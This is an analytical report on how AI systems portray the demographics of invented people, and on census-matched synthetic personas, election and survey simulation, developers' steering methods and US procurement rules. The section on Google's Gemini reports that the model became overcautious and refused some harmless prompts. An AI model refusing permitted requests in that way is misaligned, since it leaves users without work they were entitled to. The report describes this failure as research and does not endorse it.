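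They then ran an experiment in which 459 Americans searched for pictures of occupations or, in the control group, of unrelated things, and estimated the average age of people in each job. Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man. Much of this gap may reflect existing beliefs, because participants chose the pictures and may have picked a young woman for a job they already thought of as young and female. The control group also gave estimates about two years lower for jobs they associated with women. Allowing for this, the researchers attribute a further 0.8 years to the pictures.

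The same study also had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, but this part involved no human readers. When the prompt used a woman's name, the invented applicant was on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than when it used a man's name. When the model scored the résumés, it rated older applicants higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's. An employer's test database of such résumés could be exactly half women, and the women could still have less experience than the men on average.

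### Who feels that they belong

Skewed shares may affect more than readers' beliefs about percentages. In *An Image of Society* (2021), Metaxa and colleagues repeated the audit of image search with 2020 labour statistics and found little improvement. In a field where half the workers were women, 42 percent of the pictures showed women, and in a field where 22 percent of the workers were people of colour, 16 percent showed people of colour.

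In one study, people saw search results with different proportions of women and people of colour, then gave their impressions of the occupation and said whether they would feel they belonged in it. Both proportions affected the answers, and so did the participants' own gender and race. An average over all readers could therefore hide an effect on the people a designer most wants to encourage. The study measured reactions to search results, not whether anyone went on to apply for a job.

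Research on real role models suggests the same. Van der Linden and colleagues cite studies in which people who don't see themselves represented in a profession are less likely to consider it attainable, and role models who defy a stereotype raise motivation and confidence. A fictional female engineer might have a similar effect, but readers can admire her without concluding that half of all engineers are women.

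### Writing with a model

Two recent experiments tested whether a language model's stereotypes carry over into what people write. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) had 414 people write short stories, some with a tool that suggested the next word, as a phone keyboard does. For some stories, every suggestion followed a stereotype, such as "he" for a doctor, and for others, every suggestion went against it.

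Suggestions that went against the stereotype led writers to produce more counter-stereotypical stories in some scenarios, but these never outnumbered the conventional ones. Writers also rejected these suggestions more often. Stories written with a tool that suggested women and men equally often would therefore probably still be skewed. The suggestions were only one word long, though, and a model that drafts a whole story gives the user far fewer chances to override it.

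Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a recent graduate, based on a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the person's name and pronouns. Some students had no AI help, and the rest used a Llama chatbot that could write longer passages. The chatbot had neutral instructions for some of these students and, for the others, instructions to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs. The researchers counted a plan as stereotypical if more than 60 percent of American workers in the recommended job had the same gender as the graduate.

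| Plans with a stereotypical job | Model alone | Students |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | – | 45% |
| Neutral instructions | 35% | 39% |
| Biased instructions | 74% | 71% |

The biased model had a large effect, and none of the 42 students who used it reported noticing anything unusual. But the students' figures are so close to the model's own that many may have just adopted its recommendation. Nobody asked them afterwards what they believed about women's and men's work. The instructions were also deliberately biased, so this tests a badly configured assistant more than an ordinary one. The small difference between the neutral model and no AI help could easily be due to chance.

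The evidence that text from a model can change opinions is better. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which biased autocomplete suggestions changed writers' attitudes on social issues, mostly without their noticing. But those suggestions favoured one side of an issue, whereas a story about a female engineer contains no claim about how many engineers are women.

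### Accurate beliefs or wider aspirations?

None of these experiments directly compares the beliefs of people who saw census-matching output with those of people who saw equal shares, but the formula from the search experiment gives a rough estimate of the difference. For a job that is 20 percent female, people who saw an even mix would estimate women's share about 2 points higher than people who saw the real proportions. Some language models produce shares that differ much more from the workforce. If a model writes every engineer as a woman, when about 15 percent of real engineers are women, the formula gives estimates about 6 points higher than after a matching set. This assumes that stories affect estimates the way pictures do, which none of these studies tested.

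Outputs that match census shares may not leave readers with the most accurate beliefs after a single exposure, because the effect depends on what readers believed before. Suppose women are 30 percent of an occupation.

| First estimate | After pictures with 30% women | After pictures with 50% women |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.5% | 18.9% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 43.0% |

The even mix moves the first reader's belief slightly closer to the truth and the second reader's slightly further from it. The case for matching census shares is stronger over the long run if repeated exposure gradually replaces what readers already believe. Television researchers have long argued that it does, an idea known as cultivation theory, but these experiments were too short to test it.

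For someone who wants to widen aspirations, accuracy matters less than whether readers can picture themselves in the job. The findings on belonging give some support for showing more women, or more people of colour, than the workforce contains. The estimated loss of accuracy is small, at least for one set of pictures. However, these studies don't show that 50 percent is the best share. The studies of portrayal also suggest that showing a few competent, experienced women could help a reader more than showing many who are young or decorative.

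Most chatbot users also see one character at a time, not eight. One story can't show a reader how often the model makes engineers men, so any effect of the shares on that reader has to build up over many stories. Across millions of readers, the shares determine how many read about a female engineer.

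## When is matching the census the purpose?

Some users ask for invented people because they want a copy of a real population. A market researcher might survey simulated customers, and a transport planner might test a bus route on a synthetic city. If a fifth of the real residents are over 65 and hardly any of the synthetic ones are, the planner's forecast will be wrong. For these users, a departure from official figures is an error by their own standard.

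### From a census table to a persona

The usual safeguard is to have a program, rather than the model, choose the demographics. The program draws each person's sex, age, ethnicity and region at random from census data, and the model writes the rest. The program has to draw from the joint distribution, because drawing age and marital status from separate tables would produce impossible combinations, such as a widowed ten-year-old.

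Published joint tables cover only a few attributes. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) drew gender, age and ethnicity together from census figures. They then used other sources to draw religion based on ethnicity, and party based on gender and ethnicity. Each draw is reasonable, but because party was drawn without regard to religion, the two are unrelated among people of the same gender and ethnicity, such as White men. In reality, White evangelicals vote Republican far more often than White atheists.

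*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) started from the anonymised individual records of the American Community Survey, which preserve combinations of characteristics that summary tables lose. GPT-4 rejected about 8.5 percent of the profiles as inconsistent, then wrote open-ended traits, such as lifestyle, for the 1,586 in the final set. A filter like this can undo some of the matching, because a model may reject unusual but real people, who may be more common in some groups than in others.

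NVIDIA's Korean personas have a similar problem because their designers treated some attributes as independent. Bae found that women were two to three times as common in the set's male-dominated occupations as in the official figures.

### The more the model writes

*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), a position paper with large experiments, examines how the model's own contribution affects the results. The researchers sampled 1,000 people per American state and made four tiers of persona.

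| Tier | What the model adds |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nothing; age, sex, race and state come from census data |
| Objective | Facts such as income, education and occupation |
| Subjective | Personality, lifestyle, ideology and political views |
| Descriptive | A free-form biography |

A model then read each persona and chose how that person would vote. When Meta's Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted, the meta personas came closest to the 2024 presidential result. The simulated electorate moved further left as the model wrote more, until the Democratic candidate won every state, though Donald Trump actually won 31 of the 50. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted the same way, even though the models had presumably seen those results in training. The drift remained when one model wrote the personas and another voted.

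The drift also appeared outside elections. The more detail the model wrote into the personas, the more they preferred a humanities degree to a scientific one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. There were no real answers to compare these preferences with, but the biographies may explain the drift, since they were markedly cheerful, full of words like "proud" and "community", and mostly left out hardship.

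In the subjective tier, the model fills in the person's politics, which largely determines the vote. The objective tier has no such field, but its personas can still skew predictions. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, Li and Yao (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the same personas from nine states. It predicted the right winner in eight states with the meta personas but in only five with the objective ones, and the Democratic share rose in all nine.

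Eight out of nine is also only a small improvement on assuming that every state would vote as it had in 2020, which gets seven right. The predicted vote shares were much less accurate than the predicted winners. GPT-4.1 gave Kamala Harris 98.2 percent of California's meta personas and Trump none, while the real figures were 58.7 and 38.5 percent. Every Black persona voted for Harris, compared with about 83 percent of real Black voters. Giving each person the most likely answer turns a majority into near unanimity, as it does with best guesses about workers' sex.

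An easy way to improve a pipeline is to copy income, education and occupation from real respondents in the American Community Survey's individual records, which leaves the model less to invent. The records don't cover personality or politics, which would have to come from other surveys.

### Does the model already know the population?

Census tables might be unnecessary if a model had learned the census statistics in training. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested this on 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It asked them 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, without assigning a persona, and treated each model's probabilities for the options as the shares of a population giving each answer.

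The models tended to favour whichever option was labelled "A". After the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the answers were close to an even split. On average, they were no closer to the census figures than to a perfectly even split. An even split is nearly right for sex but far off for whether someone gave birth in the past year, so a match on sex alone is weak evidence that a model knows a population. The tendency toward even splits also undercuts earlier claims that models represent some groups' opinions better than others', because the best-represented groups were those whose own answers were most evenly spread.

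Those models are now out of date, and newer ones do much better when they write whole records. The best evidence comes from public health, where researchers simulate every resident of an area to study, for instance, how a disease spreads. Real records that detailed are confidential, so they build synthetic residents. *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2025) describes the same need in transport planning. Census totals don't show which attributes occur together. Travel surveys do, but they cover so few people that they can miss groups such as elderly people living alone in the countryside. Households are even harder to synthesize because their members have to be plausible together. *LLMSynthor* (2025) tests a language-model system on this task using about 15,000 South Carolina households.

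The standard method of population synthesis takes the records of real survey respondents and reweights them to match each neighbourhood's census totals, which is called raking. Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026) replaced the real respondents with invented ones in *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*. They asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate records of adults representative of Colorado and Mississippi in 2023, with answers to 14 questions from a government health survey, without giving the models any target figures. Each model wrote more than 9,000 records.

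| Question | Average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the real survey |
|---|---|
| Sex | 0.000 |
| Age | 0.010 |
| General health | 0.016 |
| Income | 0.045 |
| Heart disease | 0.049 |
| Health insurance | 0.129 |

Both models' records correctly showed Coloradans as healthier than Mississippians, though they slightly exaggerated Colorado's good health. But GPT-4.1's records included no uninsured people. They would have passed an audit of sex and age, and a health department using them to plan free clinics would have found no need for any.

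Anderson and colleagues then raked the records, reweighting them to match each census tract's totals for age, sex, ethnicity, income and education. A tract is an area of a few thousand people. The average divergence for insurance fell only from 0.129 to 0.104. GPT-4.1's populations still had no uninsured people, because there were no uninsured records to give more weight. Raking also worsened the match for some variables. For GPT-4.1's Mississippians, the divergence for body mass index rose from 0.008 to 0.048.

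The synthetic populations did reproduce the differences between tracts in poor health, with correlations to official estimates of 0.74 to 0.87, about as high as with real survey records (0.83 in both states). The census data probably explain part of this result, because poor health follows age and income closely and raking had already matched each tract's ages and incomes to the census. For insurance, the correlations were 0.59 in Colorado and 0.48 in Mississippi with real records, 0.22 and 0.26 with Gemini's records, and close to zero with GPT-4.1's.

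### Right people, wrong answers

Suppose a town wants to know how many residents support a new tram line, and asks a set of personas.

| | Share of residents | Share of personas | Real support | Personas' support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 40% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 50 and over | 60% | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| Everyone | | | 48% | 80% |

The personas are too young and far too keen on trams. The total error splits into two parts:

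simulated total − real total = Σ (persona share − resident share) × simulated support + Σ resident share × (simulated support − real support)

The first sum is the error from having the wrong mix of personas, here 2 points, and the second is the 30-point error from giving them the wrong opinions. Weighting the personas to the census removes only the first, so the estimate falls from 80 to 78 percent. No other weights would correct the estimate, because any weighted average of 90 and 70 is at least 70, and the truth is 48.

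A correct total doesn't prove that the opinions within each age group are right. If the model had given 90 percent support among the young and 20 percent among the old, the weighted total would still be 48 percent. The town would believe that the generations were 70 points apart on trams when the real gap is 20.

Both problems appear in simulations of a real survey. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models the true party, age, sex, education, income and religion of 340 Americans who had taken part in a 2022 survey, so the simulated sample matched the real one person for person on all six. When asked whether vaccines are safe, 70 percent of the real people agreed, 26 percent chose the neutral answer and 4 percent disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini had everyone agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 34 percent disagree.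 Gemini 3 Flash was about right on average but put 63 percent of people in a single response category. None of the three models gave the neutral answer for more than 5 percent of people.

A conventional statistical model using the same six facts came much closer to the real distribution. Its answers would have had to move an average of 0.16 steps on the five-point scale to match it, compared with 0.38 to 0.67 for the language models. The conventional model had the advantage of learning from other respondents' real answers. People running a simulation can fit this simpler model if they have such answers, but without them they will find it hard to tell whether 4 or 34 percent is nearer the truth.

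Models also commonly exaggerate the gaps between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models' answers with American and international surveys. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in the models' answers. A company using the models to find the group keenest on something would have picked the wrong group in at least half of the American cases.

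The same study tested whether weighting each group to its real population share would help. The divergence between Claude Haiku 4.5's answers and the American public's barely changed, from 0.0108 to 0.0109. It was already very low because the researchers had asked the model for a probability for each answer instead of a single choice. This greatly improved the totals, but demographics still explained too much of the answers.

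Personas also need to combine opinions the way real people do. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, on 52 attitudes. A persona's view on one issue predicted its views on others much better than a real person's did. A political strategist using personas to look for voters with an unexpected mix of opinions would find too few.

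Some results are more encouraging. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) scored language models on several aspects of survey validity at once. The median score was 0.695, but the best model scored 0.813, which was not clearly distinguishable from the 0.886 scored by 100 real respondents. A statistical model fitted to other people's answers scored 0.824.

The intended use matters too. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the simulated answers differed detectably from the human distribution on 20 of 22 questions, but the model ranked the questions by their average answer fairly well (correlation 0.71). That may be enough to check a draft questionnaire for items that nearly everyone will answer the same way, but not to report what share of the public holds a view.

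### Personas for training and testing

Developers also use census-based personas as imaginary users. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's tool for making these personas, reports that the Japanese company NTT DATA used the Japanese set to expand 450 legal examples to more than 138,000. Training on synthetic data raised its model's accuracy on questions from 15.3 to 79.3 percent. The gain could have come from the number and variety of the examples, and the comparison doesn't show that census proportions contributed.

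The right proportions for a test depend on its question. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) used NVIDIA's American personas to check whether models give the same facts to different kinds of people. Census shares suit a tester who wants one average for the whole country, although chatbot users are not a cross-section of residents. They are much less suitable for finding unequal treatment, because a set of 1,000 personas in census proportions would include only about seven non-Hispanic Native Americans, too few to detect any but the most obvious failures. Survey researchers solve this by interviewing more people from small groups than their population share calls for, then giving their answers less weight. A tester could do the same by using 200 personas from each group to compare groups, then applying census weights to calculate the national average.

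## What happens when developers steer outputs toward a target?

When a program draws each persona's demographics from a census table, the shares match the census almost by construction. Developers of image generators and chatbots have more often reworded the prompt or trained the model further, and those methods have hit their targets much less precisely.

### Additions the user never sees

In 2022 OpenAI began adjusting DALL-E 2's pictures whenever a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, as in "firefighter". The company wanted the pictures to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. In its internal test, users became 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. But that could mean a rise from 1 to 12 percent of users or from 8 to 96, and neither would show how closely the pictures matched the world's population.

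For DALL-E 3, ChatGPT rewrote the user's request before passing it to the image generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the people in pictures from an early trial were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI therefore tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that it described more varied people when the user hadn't specified their demographics. OpenAI scored versions of the system on how well they followed its guidelines, using a scale meaningful only for comparing versions. The new instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. When a second language model also rewrote the prompt, the score rose to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI released the 64.0 version, partly because the extra step would have slowed the system.

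The rewriting had side effects. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. A description of one person could also affect how another looked. When a prompt for a concert scene described the guitarist as Asian, the violinist, whose ethnicity was unspecified, tended to look Asian too. OpenAI aimed for variety, not a particular distribution, and conceded that the resulting mix might not match the population of any region.

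### Asking for diversity

Users can also ask for diversity themselves. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five image generators and five occupations, comparing ten pictures made with a plain prompt to ten made with added instructions to show diverse people. The table gives the share of women for two of the occupations.

| | Chief executives, plain | Chief executives, diverse | Software engineers, plain | Software engineers, diverse |
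|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Imagen 4 | 50% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% | 33% | 0% | 43% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0% | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok-2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Across all five occupations, the average share of women rose from 52 to 75 percent. The average distance from an even split hardly changed, from 37.0 to 36.6 points, because many mostly male sets became mostly female. The instructions rarely added men to mostly female sets. Four generators had shown only women as nurses, and three still did. In Grok-2's pictures of software engineers, the White share fell from 90 percent to zero.

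With ten pictures per set, each percentage is rough, but chance can't explain a switch from all men to all women. The instructions also didn't specify proportions, so a set showing only women didn't strictly violate them. Asking for "another" or "a different" Indian story had similarly erratic effects on caste.

### Showing a model its own skew

A more elaborate approach gives a language model feedback on its own output. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) asked three models to write 24 very short stories in a single answer for each of 25 occupational groups. They counted the characters by gender and ethnicity, showed each model its own counts and asked it to explain them. They then added the explanation to a new prompt that also asked for balance. For comparison, they tried a prompt that only asked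 for an "equal and balanced" mix.

| Occupational groups with exactly 12 women and 12 men | Plain prompt | Asked for balance | Asked for balance, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

For two of the three models, the simple request did better on gender than the longer prompt with explanations. The explanations seemed more useful for combinations of ethnicity and gender, such as Hispanic women. In Claude's stories, the shares of these combinations ranged from about 0.5 to 1.8 times an equal share with the simple request, and from 0.7 to 1.3 times with the explanation. But only the longer prompt asked for gender balance within each ethnicity, so the explanation may not have caused the improvement.

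### Training toward stated percentages

None of these methods lets a developer set a share of, say, 33 percent and rely on getting it. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, tried to make this possible by retraining small open models. They added special tokens to each model's vocabulary, one for each demographic group. The training adjusts the probabilities of these tokens to match the target and teaches the model to write text that fits whichever token is drawn. Given a prompt, the model draws a token at random according to the trained probabilities and then continues from it.

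The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B when the prompt explicitly asked for the worker's gender or race. The figures are total variation distances from the target, in percentage points.

| Method | Gender, US workforce shares | Gender, even split | Race, even split among five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 13 | 31 | 80 |
| Percentages stated in the prompt | 23 | 41 | 60 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on examples in the target proportions | 25 | 5 | 31 |
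| Preference training on pairs of responses | 18 | 50 | 66 |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 9 | 6 | 28 |

Stating the percentages made the gender results worse. Preference training toward an even split ended with a distance of 50, the largest possible, so the model gave every worker in an occupation the same gender. The distance of 80 for race without any intervention is also the maximum, to the nearest whole number, so nearly all the workers in each occupation were of one race. The new method's distance for gender was 6, close to the distance of about 4 that even a perfect model would show with the study's 100 outputs per occupation.

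The method barely changed scores on three of four tests of general ability, but lowered the score for following instructions from 67.6 to 65.2. It also worked for most models on occupations that weren't in the training data. An earlier study, *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025), fine-tuned models toward chosen gender shares for 225 professions, using American labour statistics.

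The method failed at the task most relevant to fiction, writing a "day in the life" story when the prompt didn't request a gender. Training left the distance from American workforce shares at 26 and the distance from an even split at 38. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's existing associations between jobs and gender become harder to override in longer texts.

A simpler way is to let an outside program choose the gender, as developers do for simulated populations. If the program draws "woman" with a probability of 33 percent and the model follows the prompt, the share of women in a thousand stories will nearly always be between 30 and 36 percent. This requires no retraining, so it also works with commercial models whose weights are secret. Raza and colleagues describe a similar system for images, Fair Diffusion, which steers the output toward chosen ratios. But the program also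 has to detect when a prompt already determines the gender.

### Google's pictures of soldiers and Vikings

In February 2024 Google added image generation to its Gemini app, and three weeks later it stopped the feature from generating images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over an apparent refusal to show white people. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024).

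In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned Gemini's image generation to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Raghavan reasoned that someone who asked for football players, or a person walking a dog, would probably not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan didn't say what mix Google had aimed for or how the tuning worked.

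Google immediately turned off the generation of pictures of people and promised to test the feature extensively before bringing it back. It began restoring the feature in August 2024, for paying users and with a newer image model.

No choice of percentages would have prevented the historical errors. Suppose a system gives every person one of four ethnicities at random. This works for the dog walker, but most of the German soldiers of 1943 will have the wrong ethnicity. Using the census shares of the present-day United States would still produce many implausible soldiers. A system that varies a demographic attribute has to decide, for each prompt, whether the user has left that attribute open.

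Deciding whether to adjust a picture is easy when the prompt states the attribute, as in Raghavan's example of "a white veterinarian with a dog". It is harder when the setting only implies it. A Viking in a history book and a Viking in a school play call for different treatment, although the prompts may differ by only a few words. Errors are also inevitable at scale. If 2 percent of a million prompts are historical and the system recognises 95 percent of those, it will wrongly alter 1,000 pictures. That is enough to cause a scandal, but an audit of totals would miss it because the overall shares would hardly change.

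### Each user sees only one

A 33 percent share of women can only describe a set of stories, because the main character of any one story either is or isn't a woman. A model that starts every conversation afresh has no record of how many women it has already written about, so it can reach 33 percent only by choosing the character's gender at random each time.

Language models have difficulty matching percentages stated in the prompt. When Jiang and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to split American workers evenly by gender, it missed by 41 points on average, equivalent to a 91 to 9 split. A person with no record of their earlier stories could still write about women half the time by tossing a coin. Developers can do the equivalent for a model by making the random draw outside it.

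When characters are drawn at random, a user who asks for ten in one answer may still suspect a skew where there is none. If each character is equally likely to be a woman or a man, only about a quarter of such lists will have five of each, and about one in nine will have at least eight of the same sex.

Developers can instead fix the mix within each list. To reach a target of 33 percent women in lists of ten characters, 70 percent of the lists would have three women and the rest four. Every list would look reasonable, and the overall share would be right. This doesn't help with small groups, since a group with a 1 percent share can appear in only one list in ten, where it makes up 10 percent of the characters.

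Whether to fix the mix or draw at random depends on what the list is for. Someone choosing ten characters for a school textbook would probably want a fixed mix. A researcher simulating ten survey respondents should use random draws, because real samples of ten people vary and a fixed mix would make the results look too stable.

Language models already seem to balance their lists to some extent. In the stories that Dimgba and colleagues collected with the plain prompt, 32 to 44 percent of the lists had exactly 12 women and 12 men, compared with the 16 percent expected from coin tosses. Women were 51.5 percent of each model's characters overall. But when van der Linden and colleagues requested one worker at a time, most models gave nearly everyone in a typical occupation the same gender. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that an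 auditor can't replace a hundred separate conversations with one request for a hundred people.

### What the American government requires

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), that sets rules about such adjustments for the AI the United States government buys. The order objects that a major AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a destructive ideology and lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the practices it associates with DEI.

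Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". The order doesn't apply to sales to other customers. Its definition of a language model covers systems that respond in natural language, but its most prominent example is about pictures.

How the order applies to an invented nurse is unclear. The truthfulness principle hardly applies, because a request for a story isn't a request for facts. The neutrality principle prohibits developers from intentionally building in ideological judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. A developer who openly states that the model varies unspecified characters therefore seems to have a better defence than one who adds hidden instructions. The order doesn't specify whether a neutral model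 would match the demographics of the workforce, match those of the population or keep whatever skew its training produced.

In December 2025, the White House budget director issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must request basic documentation from vendors and a way for users to report violations. They may also request bias test results or details of changes made to comply with another government's regulations. For image generators, agencies should use the guidance "where practicable". The memo sets no demographic shares and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

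The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has since softened part of its draft contract language. The March 2026 draft named DEI as an example of prohibited dogma. The June draft dropped the example but required contractors to "ensure" compliance rather than make commercial efforts to comply, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that technology companies objected to the "unbiased AI principles", among other things.

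The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Will (2026) writes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual prompts accurately. The government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors must report changes that materially increase bias within seven days.

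The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. In a 20 October memo, it told its purchasing staff that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them template contract language, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

### The dispute over hidden adjustments

Critics of these adjustments have a strong case when the prompt has a historical setting, as Google conceded. They can also object to the secrecy, since a user who asks for a picture of a firefighter may not know that the company has added an ethnicity to the request. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting a prompt can change its meaning or conflict with what the user wants.

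Defenders can reply that an unadjusted model isn't neutral either. A picture of a firefighter has to show somebody, and without the adjustment DALL-E 3 mostly showed people who were white, young and female. There is also no untouched default to return to, since post-training can shift the shares unintentionally. This is a good argument against leaving the outputs alone, but it doesn't justify hiding the adjustment. A developer could show users the expanded prompt and let them change it.

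Neither the European Union's AI Act nor China's 2023 rules on generative AI specify what share of fictional characters should belong to any group. The AI Act requires the data used to train and test high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. China's rules require providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex, belief and other characteristics, both when choosing training data and when generating content.
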